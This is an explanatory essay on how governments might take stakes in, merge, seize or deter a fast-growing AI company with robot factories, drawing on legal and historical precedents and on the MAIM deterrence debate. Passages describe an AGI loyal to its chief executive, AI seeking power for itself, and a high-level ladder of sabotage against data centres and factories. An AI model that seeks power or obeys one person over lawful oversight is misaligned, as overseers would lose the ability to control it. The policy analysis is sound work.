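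In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the US government 5% of the company. The stake would be worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation used in *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (The Next Web, 2026). The talks were at an early stage, according to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A few days later, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Anthropic had held no such talks, although some earlier reports had named it alongside OpenAI. No deal appears to have followed, and Porcaro's account of who controlled OpenAI in November mentions no government stake.

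The deal would have given the US government very little control even if OpenAI had completed it. A 5% stake is too small to decide shareholder votes, and a nonprofit appoints OpenAI's board. The proposals were meant to share AI's profits, and they would have given the government a financial reason to let OpenAI grow. If the Treasury expected dividends from a company's robots, the government might be slower to limit how many the company built.

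### Taking in the whole company

A government that wanted more than a stake could enter a **partnership**, in which the company keeps its owners but does its most sensitive work jointly with the state. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes one led by the United States and its allies. It would begin with a pilot project and gradually absorb other projects until all the largest training runs took place in a few heavily guarded facilities. Companies would join partly to get advanced chips. Belfield also expected training to become too expensive for almost any private company. Investors have since valued AI companies at around a trillion dollars, so these companies need a partner less than he expected.

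Under an older model for factories, the US Army owns several ammunition plants that private contractors run. The contractor supplies the managers and expertise, but the Army keeps the plant if the relationship breaks down.

In a **forced merger**, the government would make rival AI companies move their models, chips and staff into one state project. Congress could order this directly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a less direct route: the president could use the Defense Production Act to direct so much computing power to the project that nobody outside it could train a frontier model. The paper adds that lawyers disagree about whether this would work without Congress or the courts. A merger would end competition between the companies. If they also owned factories, it would create the industrial giant that the government had feared, but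 the government would run it.

In a **purchase**, the government buys the shares, with or without the owners' agreement, and replaces the board. In a **temporary seizure**, the owners keep their shares while officials run the company, pay them something like rent and later return control.

### Four precedents

The English East India Company is the clearest case of a company with its own army. By the 1850s it had more than 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, and governed much of the subcontinent. The British state took control of it in stages. In 1773, when the company needed a government loan, Parliament began to regulate how it ruled Bengal. In 1784 Parliament restricted the company's wars and put its political decisions under a government board. It ended most of the company's trading monopoly in India in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833. The Crown took over the company's territory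 and army only in 1858, after a huge rebellion. This last transfer changed less than it seemed to, because the company had long been running India on the British government's behalf.

Governments can therefore take over even an armed company gradually, but Britain had 85 years to take over the East India Company. The company's conquests were slow, it repeatedly needed Parliament to renew its charter, and its army was months away from Britain by sea. An AI company whose factories doubled every year would not need a charter renewed, and it would be based in the country whose government was trying to control it.

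A government can take over an industry quickly if the law already allows it, as the United States did with its railways. In August 1916 Congress authorised the president to take over transport systems in wartime. By December 1917 the country was at war and freight had backed up badly around the eastern ports, so President Woodrow Wilson announced that he would take control of the railways, and did so two days later. Most of the managers stayed, under the Treasury secretary, William McAdoo. Congress set the rent paid to the railway companies at their average operating income over three earlier years, and promised to return the railways after the war. The unions wanted the government to keep the railways, but it gave them back in March 1920, having lost more than $1 billion.

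The railways were about the same size when the government returned them to their owners. An AI company that doubled in size every year under state management would be about 4.5 times larger after the same 26 months, so the government would have postponed the danger only to return a much stronger company. Rent based on past earnings would also be far too low for a company growing that fast, so its owners would have good reason to sue.

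Congress reserved nuclear technology for the state in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act made the government the only owner of fissionable material and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. It banned patents on atomic weapons and made information about them secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside the government. Private firms still did much of the work under government contract, as General Electric did at the Hanford plutonium plant. In 1954 Congress began to let companies own reactors.

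No powerful owners stood in the way of the act because the government had built the atomic industry itself during the war, and the industry had no customers who might object. Frontier AI, by contrast, is a commercial product with users all over the world, and robots are useful to nearly every industry. Congress could more plausibly reserve something narrower for the state, such as the most capable models or factories above a certain size, but it would then have to define the limit and pay anyone already over it.

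President Harry Truman had no law like Wilson's when he ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize companies in labour disputes. The Defense Production Act's requisition power was still in force, but the government's lawyers told the Court that the Act's procedures were too slow for the crisis.

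The decision took 55 days, and the steel companies got their mills back. An AI company might not recover as fully, because officials could copy its models and robot designs in that time, and a judge who ordered them to return the copies would find it hard to check that they had. The steel case also arose from a pay dispute. A court might give a president more leeway against a company that could defy the state, but the ruling doesn't guarantee that.

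### Authority and price

Presidents would therefore need Congress for most of the stronger forms of intervention. Harrell notes that the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 also requires an agency to have legal authority before it acquires a corporation that will act as an agency, which may rule out majority stakes without a vote in Congress. Congress also has to provide the money. A company's consent avoids most of these problems, so a government would find it much easier to get a golden share early, from a company that still wanted its goodwill, than to seize a strong company later.

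The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property it takes, which courts normally set at the market price. In Porcaro's example, the government could take a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each for about $200 million, or 51% of it for $102 million. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it prepared to list its shares. At that price, 51% would cost $714 billion, and the whole company would cost about 160 times what the government paid for its Intel stake. These sums are enormous, but not impossible for a government that spends about $7 trillion a year and can borrow.

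Anthropic's share structure might let the government take control for less money, by seizing only the Class F and Class T shares. Courts generally base compensation on what the owner lost, not what the government gained, and these shares have no claim on Anthropic's value. Porcaro thinks that control must be worth something, but that the price could be far below $1.4 trillion. Other shareholders would have a weak case because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put its mission ahead of profits, and it has warned investors that the trust may act against their financial interests.

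Porcaro admits that a court might be sceptical of such a novel approach. Ordinary shareholders would also have a stronger case if officials then closed factories or stopped selling a product, because the shareholders could argue that the government had in effect taken their property too. A government that seized an industrial AI company to stop its growth would be taking such steps, so the cheap version is better suited to a government that wants to run the company than to one that wants to shrink it.

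In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the government should take AI companies without paying for them. Readers had first thought he was proposing a bailout, partly because France paid huge sums when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. He argues that AI executives control a weapon of mass destruction, that the issue is one of sovereignty, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take their companies. But the Act doesn't clearly allow seizures, and no act of Congress can override the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property for public use. Pension funds and employees also own shares in these companies, so confiscation would hurt many people besides the executives.

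A temporary seizure also costs the government money. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and in 1949 the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners for the customers they had lost as well as for the use of the building. An AI company whose customers moved to a rival during a seizure could make the same claim.

### Staff, foreign assets and machines

The government can buy a company but can't force its engineers to work there. Many of them own shares, so a purchase at the market price would give them both a reason to leave and the money to do so. When the Crown took over the East India Company's army, thousands of its European soldiers objected that nobody had asked them to re-enlist, and about 10,000 took their discharge. The Crown could recruit other soldiers, but a government that lost the few hundred people who knew how to train a frontier model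 might find replacements only at rival companies.

If AI systems did most of the research and ran most of the factories, the company would lose less when its staff left. But the remaining staff would be the only people who understood how to direct those systems, so each would have more power to obstruct a takeover.

Assets abroad are harder for a government to seize. If it took over the parent company, it would normally inherit the parent's shares in foreign subsidiaries, but if the company saw the takeover coming, it could transfer control of them first. In 1981, while the French government was preparing to nationalise the bank Paribas, control of the bank's Swiss and Belgian subsidiaries passed to a group outside the state's reach. An AI company could similarly sell a foreign factory to friendly investors, or put a copy of its model on servers in another country. The copy matters more,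 because the company could make it without giving anything up.

After a seizure, officials would need to be able to operate the company's machines. Truman's commerce secretary kept the steel mills running by telling the existing managers to carry on. An AI company's factories might depend on passwords, software keys and a model that only a few employees knew how to operate. Someone who wanted to resist could delete the keys. To prevent this, the government would have to secure the data centres and the staff with access to them at about the same time and without warning.

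A government that took over an AI company could manage today's models, since the Pentagon already runs Claude on its own networks without Anthropic having access. Control of future models may depend more on whom their developers have trained them to obey. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) predicts that a privately built AGI would follow either the chief executive or the company's formal governance. If the AI followed whoever lawfully controlled the board, new directors could take command of the factories at once. If it followed the chief executive personally, the government would own the factories but would have to retrain or replace the AI before it could rely on them to operate.

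### Whether it should happen

The best argument for state control is legitimacy. Forethought's note points out that nobody designed corporate governance to control political power. If a company's AI became powerful enough to dominate other institutions, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if the board stayed in charge, it would answer to the largest shareholders, who are a small part of society, whereas voters can remove a government. The note says its conclusions are weakly held, and it considers only the possibility that an AGI project becomes a de facto world government.

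It also argues that a private company is the least likely kind of project to get that far. The company's government starts out with much more force, can watch what the company is doing, and can step in once the danger is clear. If government intervention is likely anyway, a country that leaves AGI to private companies will probably end up with a state project set up in haste and without other countries. This supports preparing for a takeover more clearly than carrying one out early. Congress authorised the seizure of the railways 16 months before Wilson needed it, and their owners kept running them in the meantime.

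Security is another argument for a state project. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from determined foreign states without government help. The government could guard a few sites better than many, but it could also help protect a company's weights without owning the company.

Supporters of public control also want the public to benefit. If machines do most of the work, the owners of the machines will get most of the income, and Sanders's fund would make the public one of the owners. This is a reasonable aim, but a tax could raise the same money without public control of the factories.

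The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, prefers broad taxes and general rules to any state ownership, including stakes. It argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and that competing companies find out faster than officials can. It also argues that companies with the government as a partner would put their effort into pleasing politicians. It cites Alfred Kahn, the economist President Jimmy Carter put in charge of airline regulation. Kahn concluded that the regulator had become so protective of the airlines that the only remedy was to abolish it. The institute also worries that officials with a say in an AI company could press it to change its models' answers.

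R Street's argument about competition is persuasive for the AI industry of 2026, where several strong companies compete. It is much weaker when applied to a company that has already bought most of the world's AI chips and is outbuilding everyone else, because that company would have ended the competition R Street wants to protect. The worries about favouritism and speech would be just as strong, and might be stronger, because the government would be taking over the only company that mattered.

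In 2024 a US congressional commission on China called for a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Researchers who expect soft nationalization doubt that this approach would suit AI. The Manhattan Project built a new industry for one customer, whereas frontier AI already involves tens of thousands of people and enormous private investment, and at a company like Google it is part of nearly every product. Taking AI out of such a company would damage businesses that pose no threat. Like the Cairo Review essay, these researchers expect full state ownership only as a last resort. That seems right for AI models, but a government could turn to ownership sooner if the company had factories, because the company's growth would weaken the milder controls.

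The most serious objection to a takeover is that it moves the company's power to the government without reducing it. A hurried seizure by the executive branch could begin the kind of coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear, because no separate company would be left to refuse an order. The US Steel share is a small example of the problem, since the company's charter gives the share's powers to one man by name. State ownership is safer if several institutions have to agree before anyone can use the factories for force.

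### Safeguards for a state project

After interviewing experts, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features meant to make a centralised US government AGI project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development.

- **Reporting.** Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever computing power rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. Staff could dissent through a representative who kept them anonymous.
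- **Pauses.** Both engineers and leaders could stop work in an emergency, and each new stage would need a positive argument that it was safe.
- **A board with binding authority.** Congress would give technical experts the power to block new training runs or wider permissions for an AI system.
- **Separate auditors.** A team that didn't manage the risks would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
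- **A geopolitics division.** It would follow rivals' progress and prepare for military threats, theft of the model and attempts by insiders to seize power.
- **Verification research.** Engineers would develop ways to check that countries were keeping to any agreement on AI.
- **Limits on automated research.** The board would decide how much authority AI systems could have over the work.

For urgent reports, she suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to get critical warnings to the president. In its first year, the system cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. That speed could be valuable in a project where an AI's abilities might change within days, if the person receiving the warning wanted to act on it.

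A board is the strongest of these safeguards on paper, but a president who could dismiss its members could probably bypass it. The list is about AI research and doesn't cover factories. A project that inherited a million robots would need rules about who could give them orders. Congress might require two separate agencies to approve any update to the robots' software. It might also require inspectors to count the robots and report directly to Congress.

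Forethought's note proposes that a coalition of democracies govern the project, so that if one member became authoritarian the others could resist. Votes would be weighted so that small countries didn't have disproportionate power, and the weights would be fixed so that no member could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, for instance with digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after a set number of years, as the first agreement for the satellite organisation Intelsat did, because its founders would know too little to design a permanent one. The United States would have to agree to give up some control over its most powerful company before it was sure that it needed the coalition's protection.

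## How foreign governments might respond

A country outside such a coalition would have no vote on what the company built, and its courts would have no authority over the headquarters. It might also doubt that the company was separate from its home government. DeepMind, a Google company, built the program AlphaGo to play the board game Go. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked AlphaGo's success to the power of the American state. The Pentagon has since given them more reason to make that connection by awarding Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

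Foreign governments can't give the company orders, but some of them control things it needs.

### Plants, magnets and customers

Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the leading country. If it does, host governments could tax many of the company's factories, put officials in charge of them, or seize them.

In 2025 the Netherlands intervened in Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The Dutch government feared that Nexperia's chief executive was moving technology and production to China. In September it used a 1952 law to give itself a veto over the company's decisions, and a court suspended the chief executive. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's plant in Guangdong, which packaged most of the company's chips, and carmakers in several countries ran short of them. The Dutch government controlled the head office but couldn't replace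 the Chinese plant, and it suspended its order in November.

An AI company would be harder for foreign governments to pressure in some ways. If its AI ran a German factory from a data centre in Texas, the company could cut the connection if Germany seized the factory, leaving Germany with idle robots. The company could also build its new factories elsewhere. If its number of factories doubled every year, half of those it would own next year would not exist yet, so a country that taxed the existing ones heavily might not get any more.

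Materials may give foreign governments more leverage than factories do. China makes about 90% of the world's strongest permanent magnets, which are used in the motors of robots, cars and drones. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several rare-earth elements and for magnets that contain them. Elon Musk told investors that month that the rule was affecting Tesla's Optimus robot, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets wouldn't be used for military purposes. So China was already asking about military uses when Tesla had made hardly any of these robots. A company can design motors without rare earths or buy magnets elsewhere, but either would take time.

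Governments can also keep the company's products out. A US rule of January 2025 bans cars with certain Chinese software, starting with the 2027 model year, partly because someone in China might be able to control them remotely. Any other country could apply the same reasoning to robots that get their software updates from the United States. Such a ban would protect that country from hijacked robots and reduce the company's income, but the country's industries would have to do without the best robots.

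### Trading blocs

One mid-sized country that refused to trade would mostly hurt itself. Davidson's essay for Forethought explains why a large group might do better. He uses a simple model in which an economy grows faster as it gets bigger:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is its output at the start and *k* is the same for everyone. Countries that trade freely with one another count as a single economy, because they share what they need for growth.

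Suppose the United States has 25% of world output and stops trading with a bloc of all other countries. If the bloc starts out growing at 30% a year, the United States starts at 10%. After three years, the bloc's output has risen tenfold and US output by about 40%, so the US share has fallen to less than 5%. A company with a fraction of 1% of the world's industry would do far worse if nobody traded with it.

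But the model assumes everyone gets advanced AI at the same time. A bloc that owned most of the factories but had no frontier AI might lose to a company that had frontier AI but few factories. The bloc's members would need to pool chips and researchers as well as markets, or make sure at least two AI companies were competing for their business.

Davidson also expects a sudden break in trade to be very damaging, because no country makes everything it needs. He imagines output falling to a third of its previous level on both sides. A country with more than half of the world's output could accept that loss and still pull ahead later. The bloc's threat would work best while the company was small, because a company that still bought its lithography machines and magnets abroad could not recover in the same way.

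The bloc would also have to hold together. Davidson points out that if 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members might therefore worry about being left behind next, and the company could exploit that worry by offering one of them cheap robots in exchange for leaving. Davidson thinks a common ideology could keep a bloc together, and that the most likely bloc is the United States and its allies, who already produce more than half of the world's output. In that case, Germany and Japan would be helping the American company grow, while China and Russia would be outside the bloc.

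### Sabotage as deterrence

A foreign government that couldn't outgrow the company could try to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that states would respond this way to any bid for dominance through AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues ask what China would do if an American project came close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive work. If the Americans lost control of it, China would be in danger along with everyone else. If they kept control, they might be able to dominate China. Either way, China would have a reason to disable the project, and the United States would have the same reason to disable a Chinese one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine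 of mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists, without any treaty, and should discourage both sides from trying for a monopoly.

They describe a ladder of increasingly serious attacks. The last column below extends it to a company with robot factories.

| Step | Against an AI project | Against robot factories |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and offices | Counting factories from space, copying robot designs |
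| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, quietly spoiling training runs | Supplying faulty parts, corrupting control software |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code | Shutting down production lines, wiping the robots' software |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants | Strikes on factories, chip plants or ports |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to unrelated assets | Much the same |

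Hendrycks and colleagues consider data centres easy targets. Nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles, and one deep underground would take three to five times as long to build. Training runs are also unpredictable, so engineers may not realise that a hacker is sabotaging one. To stop sabotage from leading to war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance what each step on the escalation ladder means, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that rivals leave ordinary AI services alone.

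Critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Deterrence requires a line that both sides can see, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to follow each other's progress than the proposal suggests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from AI, agrees, and its *Refining MAIM* adds that sabotage might fail to stop the progress it targeted, which would make the threat less believable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that AI companies' security would have to be good enough to stop criminals from stealing a model but bad enough to let foreign states watch and interfere.

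*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even a successful standoff would probably be temporary, because chips and algorithms will keep improving. It also warns that each state would want AI that strongly favoured its own side and policed its rivals, which could make the AI more likely to seek power for itself. But it finds that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation, so these problems don't settle whether to attempt deterrence.

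In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into a permanent advantage. They may be right, but history suggests that governments are cautious about how they intervene. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't do it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's enrichment plant, was a covert operation. Both cases make milder responses, such as covert sabotage, more believable than missile strikes on a nuclear-armed country.

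### Factories as a trigger

The proposal mostly covers data centres and training runs, and the only factories it mentions as targets are those that make AI chips. Industrial growth would make an AI company easier for foreign governments to monitor, because a building the size of Terafab, the power lines that feed it and the company's imports of machine tools are harder to hide than a model.

A rival government that knew about the factories would still struggle to decide when to act. A training run has a beginning and an end, whereas factories accumulate gradually and have innocent uses at every stage. If Beijing announced that it would attack any company with more than ten million robots, it would have to justify choosing that number over a slightly higher or lower one. By the time a large robot industry was visible, the AI that designed it would already exist, so destroying a data centre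 might come too late.

Factories that can replace themselves are also poor targets. If an attack destroys a fraction *f* of the company's capacity, and the rest keeps growing at the same rate, the delay is

log₂(1 / (1 − *f*)) doubling times.

Destroying half of the company's factories would set it back by one doubling, and destroying 90% would set it back by about 3.3. The larger loss would take more than three years to rebuild if the company doubles every year, or ten months if it doubles every three months, and then the attacker would have to strike again. An attack therefore gains the most time against a slowly growing company, where other measures could still work. It would also kill people on American soil. Hackers might do better by corrupting the software that all the factories share, but the company could keep clean copies.

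### China and its own AI companies

A foreign government can avoid most of these risks by focusing on companies it already controls. China did this in 2026, when it took back a company that an American firm had bought.

In March 2025, the Beijing firm Butterfly Effect launched Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research with little supervision. That summer the firm moved its headquarters and team to Singapore. Meta completed its purchase of Manus in late December for about $2 billion. On 8 January China's commerce ministry said it would look into the deal, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026).

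In March officials called two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing with the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. *AI Is Already a National Security Concern* (2026), from the newsletter Control Plane, reported that the officials told them not to leave the country during the review. On 27 April the agency banned the purchase in a single sentence and ordered the parties to undo it.

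The agency used foreign investment rules that Beijing had never publicly used to stop a deal, according to Trivium China's *China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project", not to a particular legal entity. It concludes that a company can't escape Chinese review by moving abroad if its founders, core technology or research still have ties to China.

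Meta complied. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that Meta had cut Manus off from its data and told staff to phase out the product. Manus's former main shareholders, Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, bought it back for $2 billion, and it became independent again on 1 September under its founders, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

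On 8 October Manus announced it had raised more than $500 million. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) put the company's value at $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid, and reported that both founders could travel again. Manus's overseas headquarters were still in Singapore, but all 17 jobs it advertised that day were in Beijing, and most of its capital was now Chinese. A person close to the deal suggested that Beijing could treat other Chinese multinationals the same way. Manus may list its shares in Hong Kong, though AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reported that it wouldn't start the process before 2027.

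Beijing undid Meta's purchase of Manus without owning Manus or controlling the country where it was based. It had power over two of the founders, and Meta had a reason to avoid a worse dispute. The reversal came about eight months after the deal was completed, which would be slow against a company that doubled in size every three months. It may also hurt Beijing, since founders who expect to sell to foreigners now have a reason to leave China earlier and cut their ties more thoroughly. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) predicted that the decision would chill China's AI industry.

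The Manus case is weak evidence about how China would treat a Chinese company that was growing too strong at home, because Manus had no factories and Beijing objected to technology leaving China. Ant Group, a financial technology company, is a better precedent. In November 2020, regulators blocked its share listing two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them.

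### Which kind of state builds faster

Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, so a country that was not the first to develop AGI could still expand its industry faster than the country that was.

China could outgrow the United States in an automated economy partly because it invests more of its output, around 40% compared with around 20%. Ignoring wear and tear, a state that reinvests twice the share of its output in such an economy grows twice as fast. If one economy doubles every two years and another, initially twice as large, doubles every four, the first catches up in four years. An authoritarian government can also hold down consumption, clear land and approve power plants with less resistance from voters and courts. China already has a large base, having installed more than half of the world's new industrial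 robots in 2024.

Officials with the power to order new factories can choose the wrong ones, as China's repeated gluts of steel show. A ruling party that fears independent centres of power may also hold back its best companies, as China's did with Ant Group. The factories would also need AI that could run them, which the state would have to develop, buy or steal.

If Beijing believed it would win the industrial race, it would have less reason to sabotage an American company.

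### Reassuring other governments

The American government could also try to convince rivals that they have nothing to fear. Patell and Guest's measures concern a government's own restraint, but much of their argument also applies to a company that rivals see as part of the state.

Before risking a preventive war, a rival would have to believe that AI could give a country overwhelming power, that the United States was about to get that power, and that it would use it to destroy the rival's independence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing gives each of these a 60% chance if the ones before it are true. The overall danger is then about 22%, and if Beijing would fight only above 30%, it waits. If new factories made Beijing 90% sure of each of the first two, the danger would rise to 49%, and Washington would have to bring Beijing's estimate of the third below 37% to prevent a war. Partial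 reassurance could therefore be enough, but reassuring Beijing gets harder as the company grows.

Private assurances from diplomats are weak evidence of a state's intentions because the state gives up nothing by making them. Gestures that require a large sacrifice don't work well either, because an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from being left alone and would make the same sacrifice. In Patell and Guest's basic model, a promise restrains an aggressive state only if the state would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination.

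One proposal is to combine several weaker measures. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could get more oversight of secret weapons programmes and a say before any first strike. The wording of new rules would matter, since one earlier bill covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, which might leave out a quick attack by robots. New rules could also backfire by leading foreign governments to think the United States was about to have weapons that needed them. Rules for the armed forces wouldn't bind a private company's robots unless Congress extended them.

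A more speculative idea is for a country to back its promises by putting valuable assets where another country can take them. The United States could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. An industrial company with plants in many countries would unintentionally give their governments similar leverage. The assets would have to be large enough to matter, though, and a country with overwhelming power might take them back.

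A government takeover of the company could calm foreign governments that mainly feared its owner. They could then negotiate with one government and hold it responsible, without the confusion that surrounded the Starlink slowdown in Ukraine. A government can also sign a treaty limiting its own factories, which a company can't do.

If foreign governments mainly feared the United States, a US government takeover of the company would alarm them more. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a government-run project to build superintelligence for this reason. They expect China to find such a project easily by satellite, see it as a bid for global control, and act before it succeeded. Foreign governments could see nationalized robot factories in much the same way, especially if the Pentagon ran them.

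Foreign governments would probably care more about what the American government did after a takeover than about who owned the shares. They would be reassured if it stopped the company's expansion and let inspectors in, but not if it ordered a million drones. However, Beijing would have little reason to trust American inspectors, and Washington might be unwilling to let Chinese inspectors into the country's most valuable company just after taking it over.
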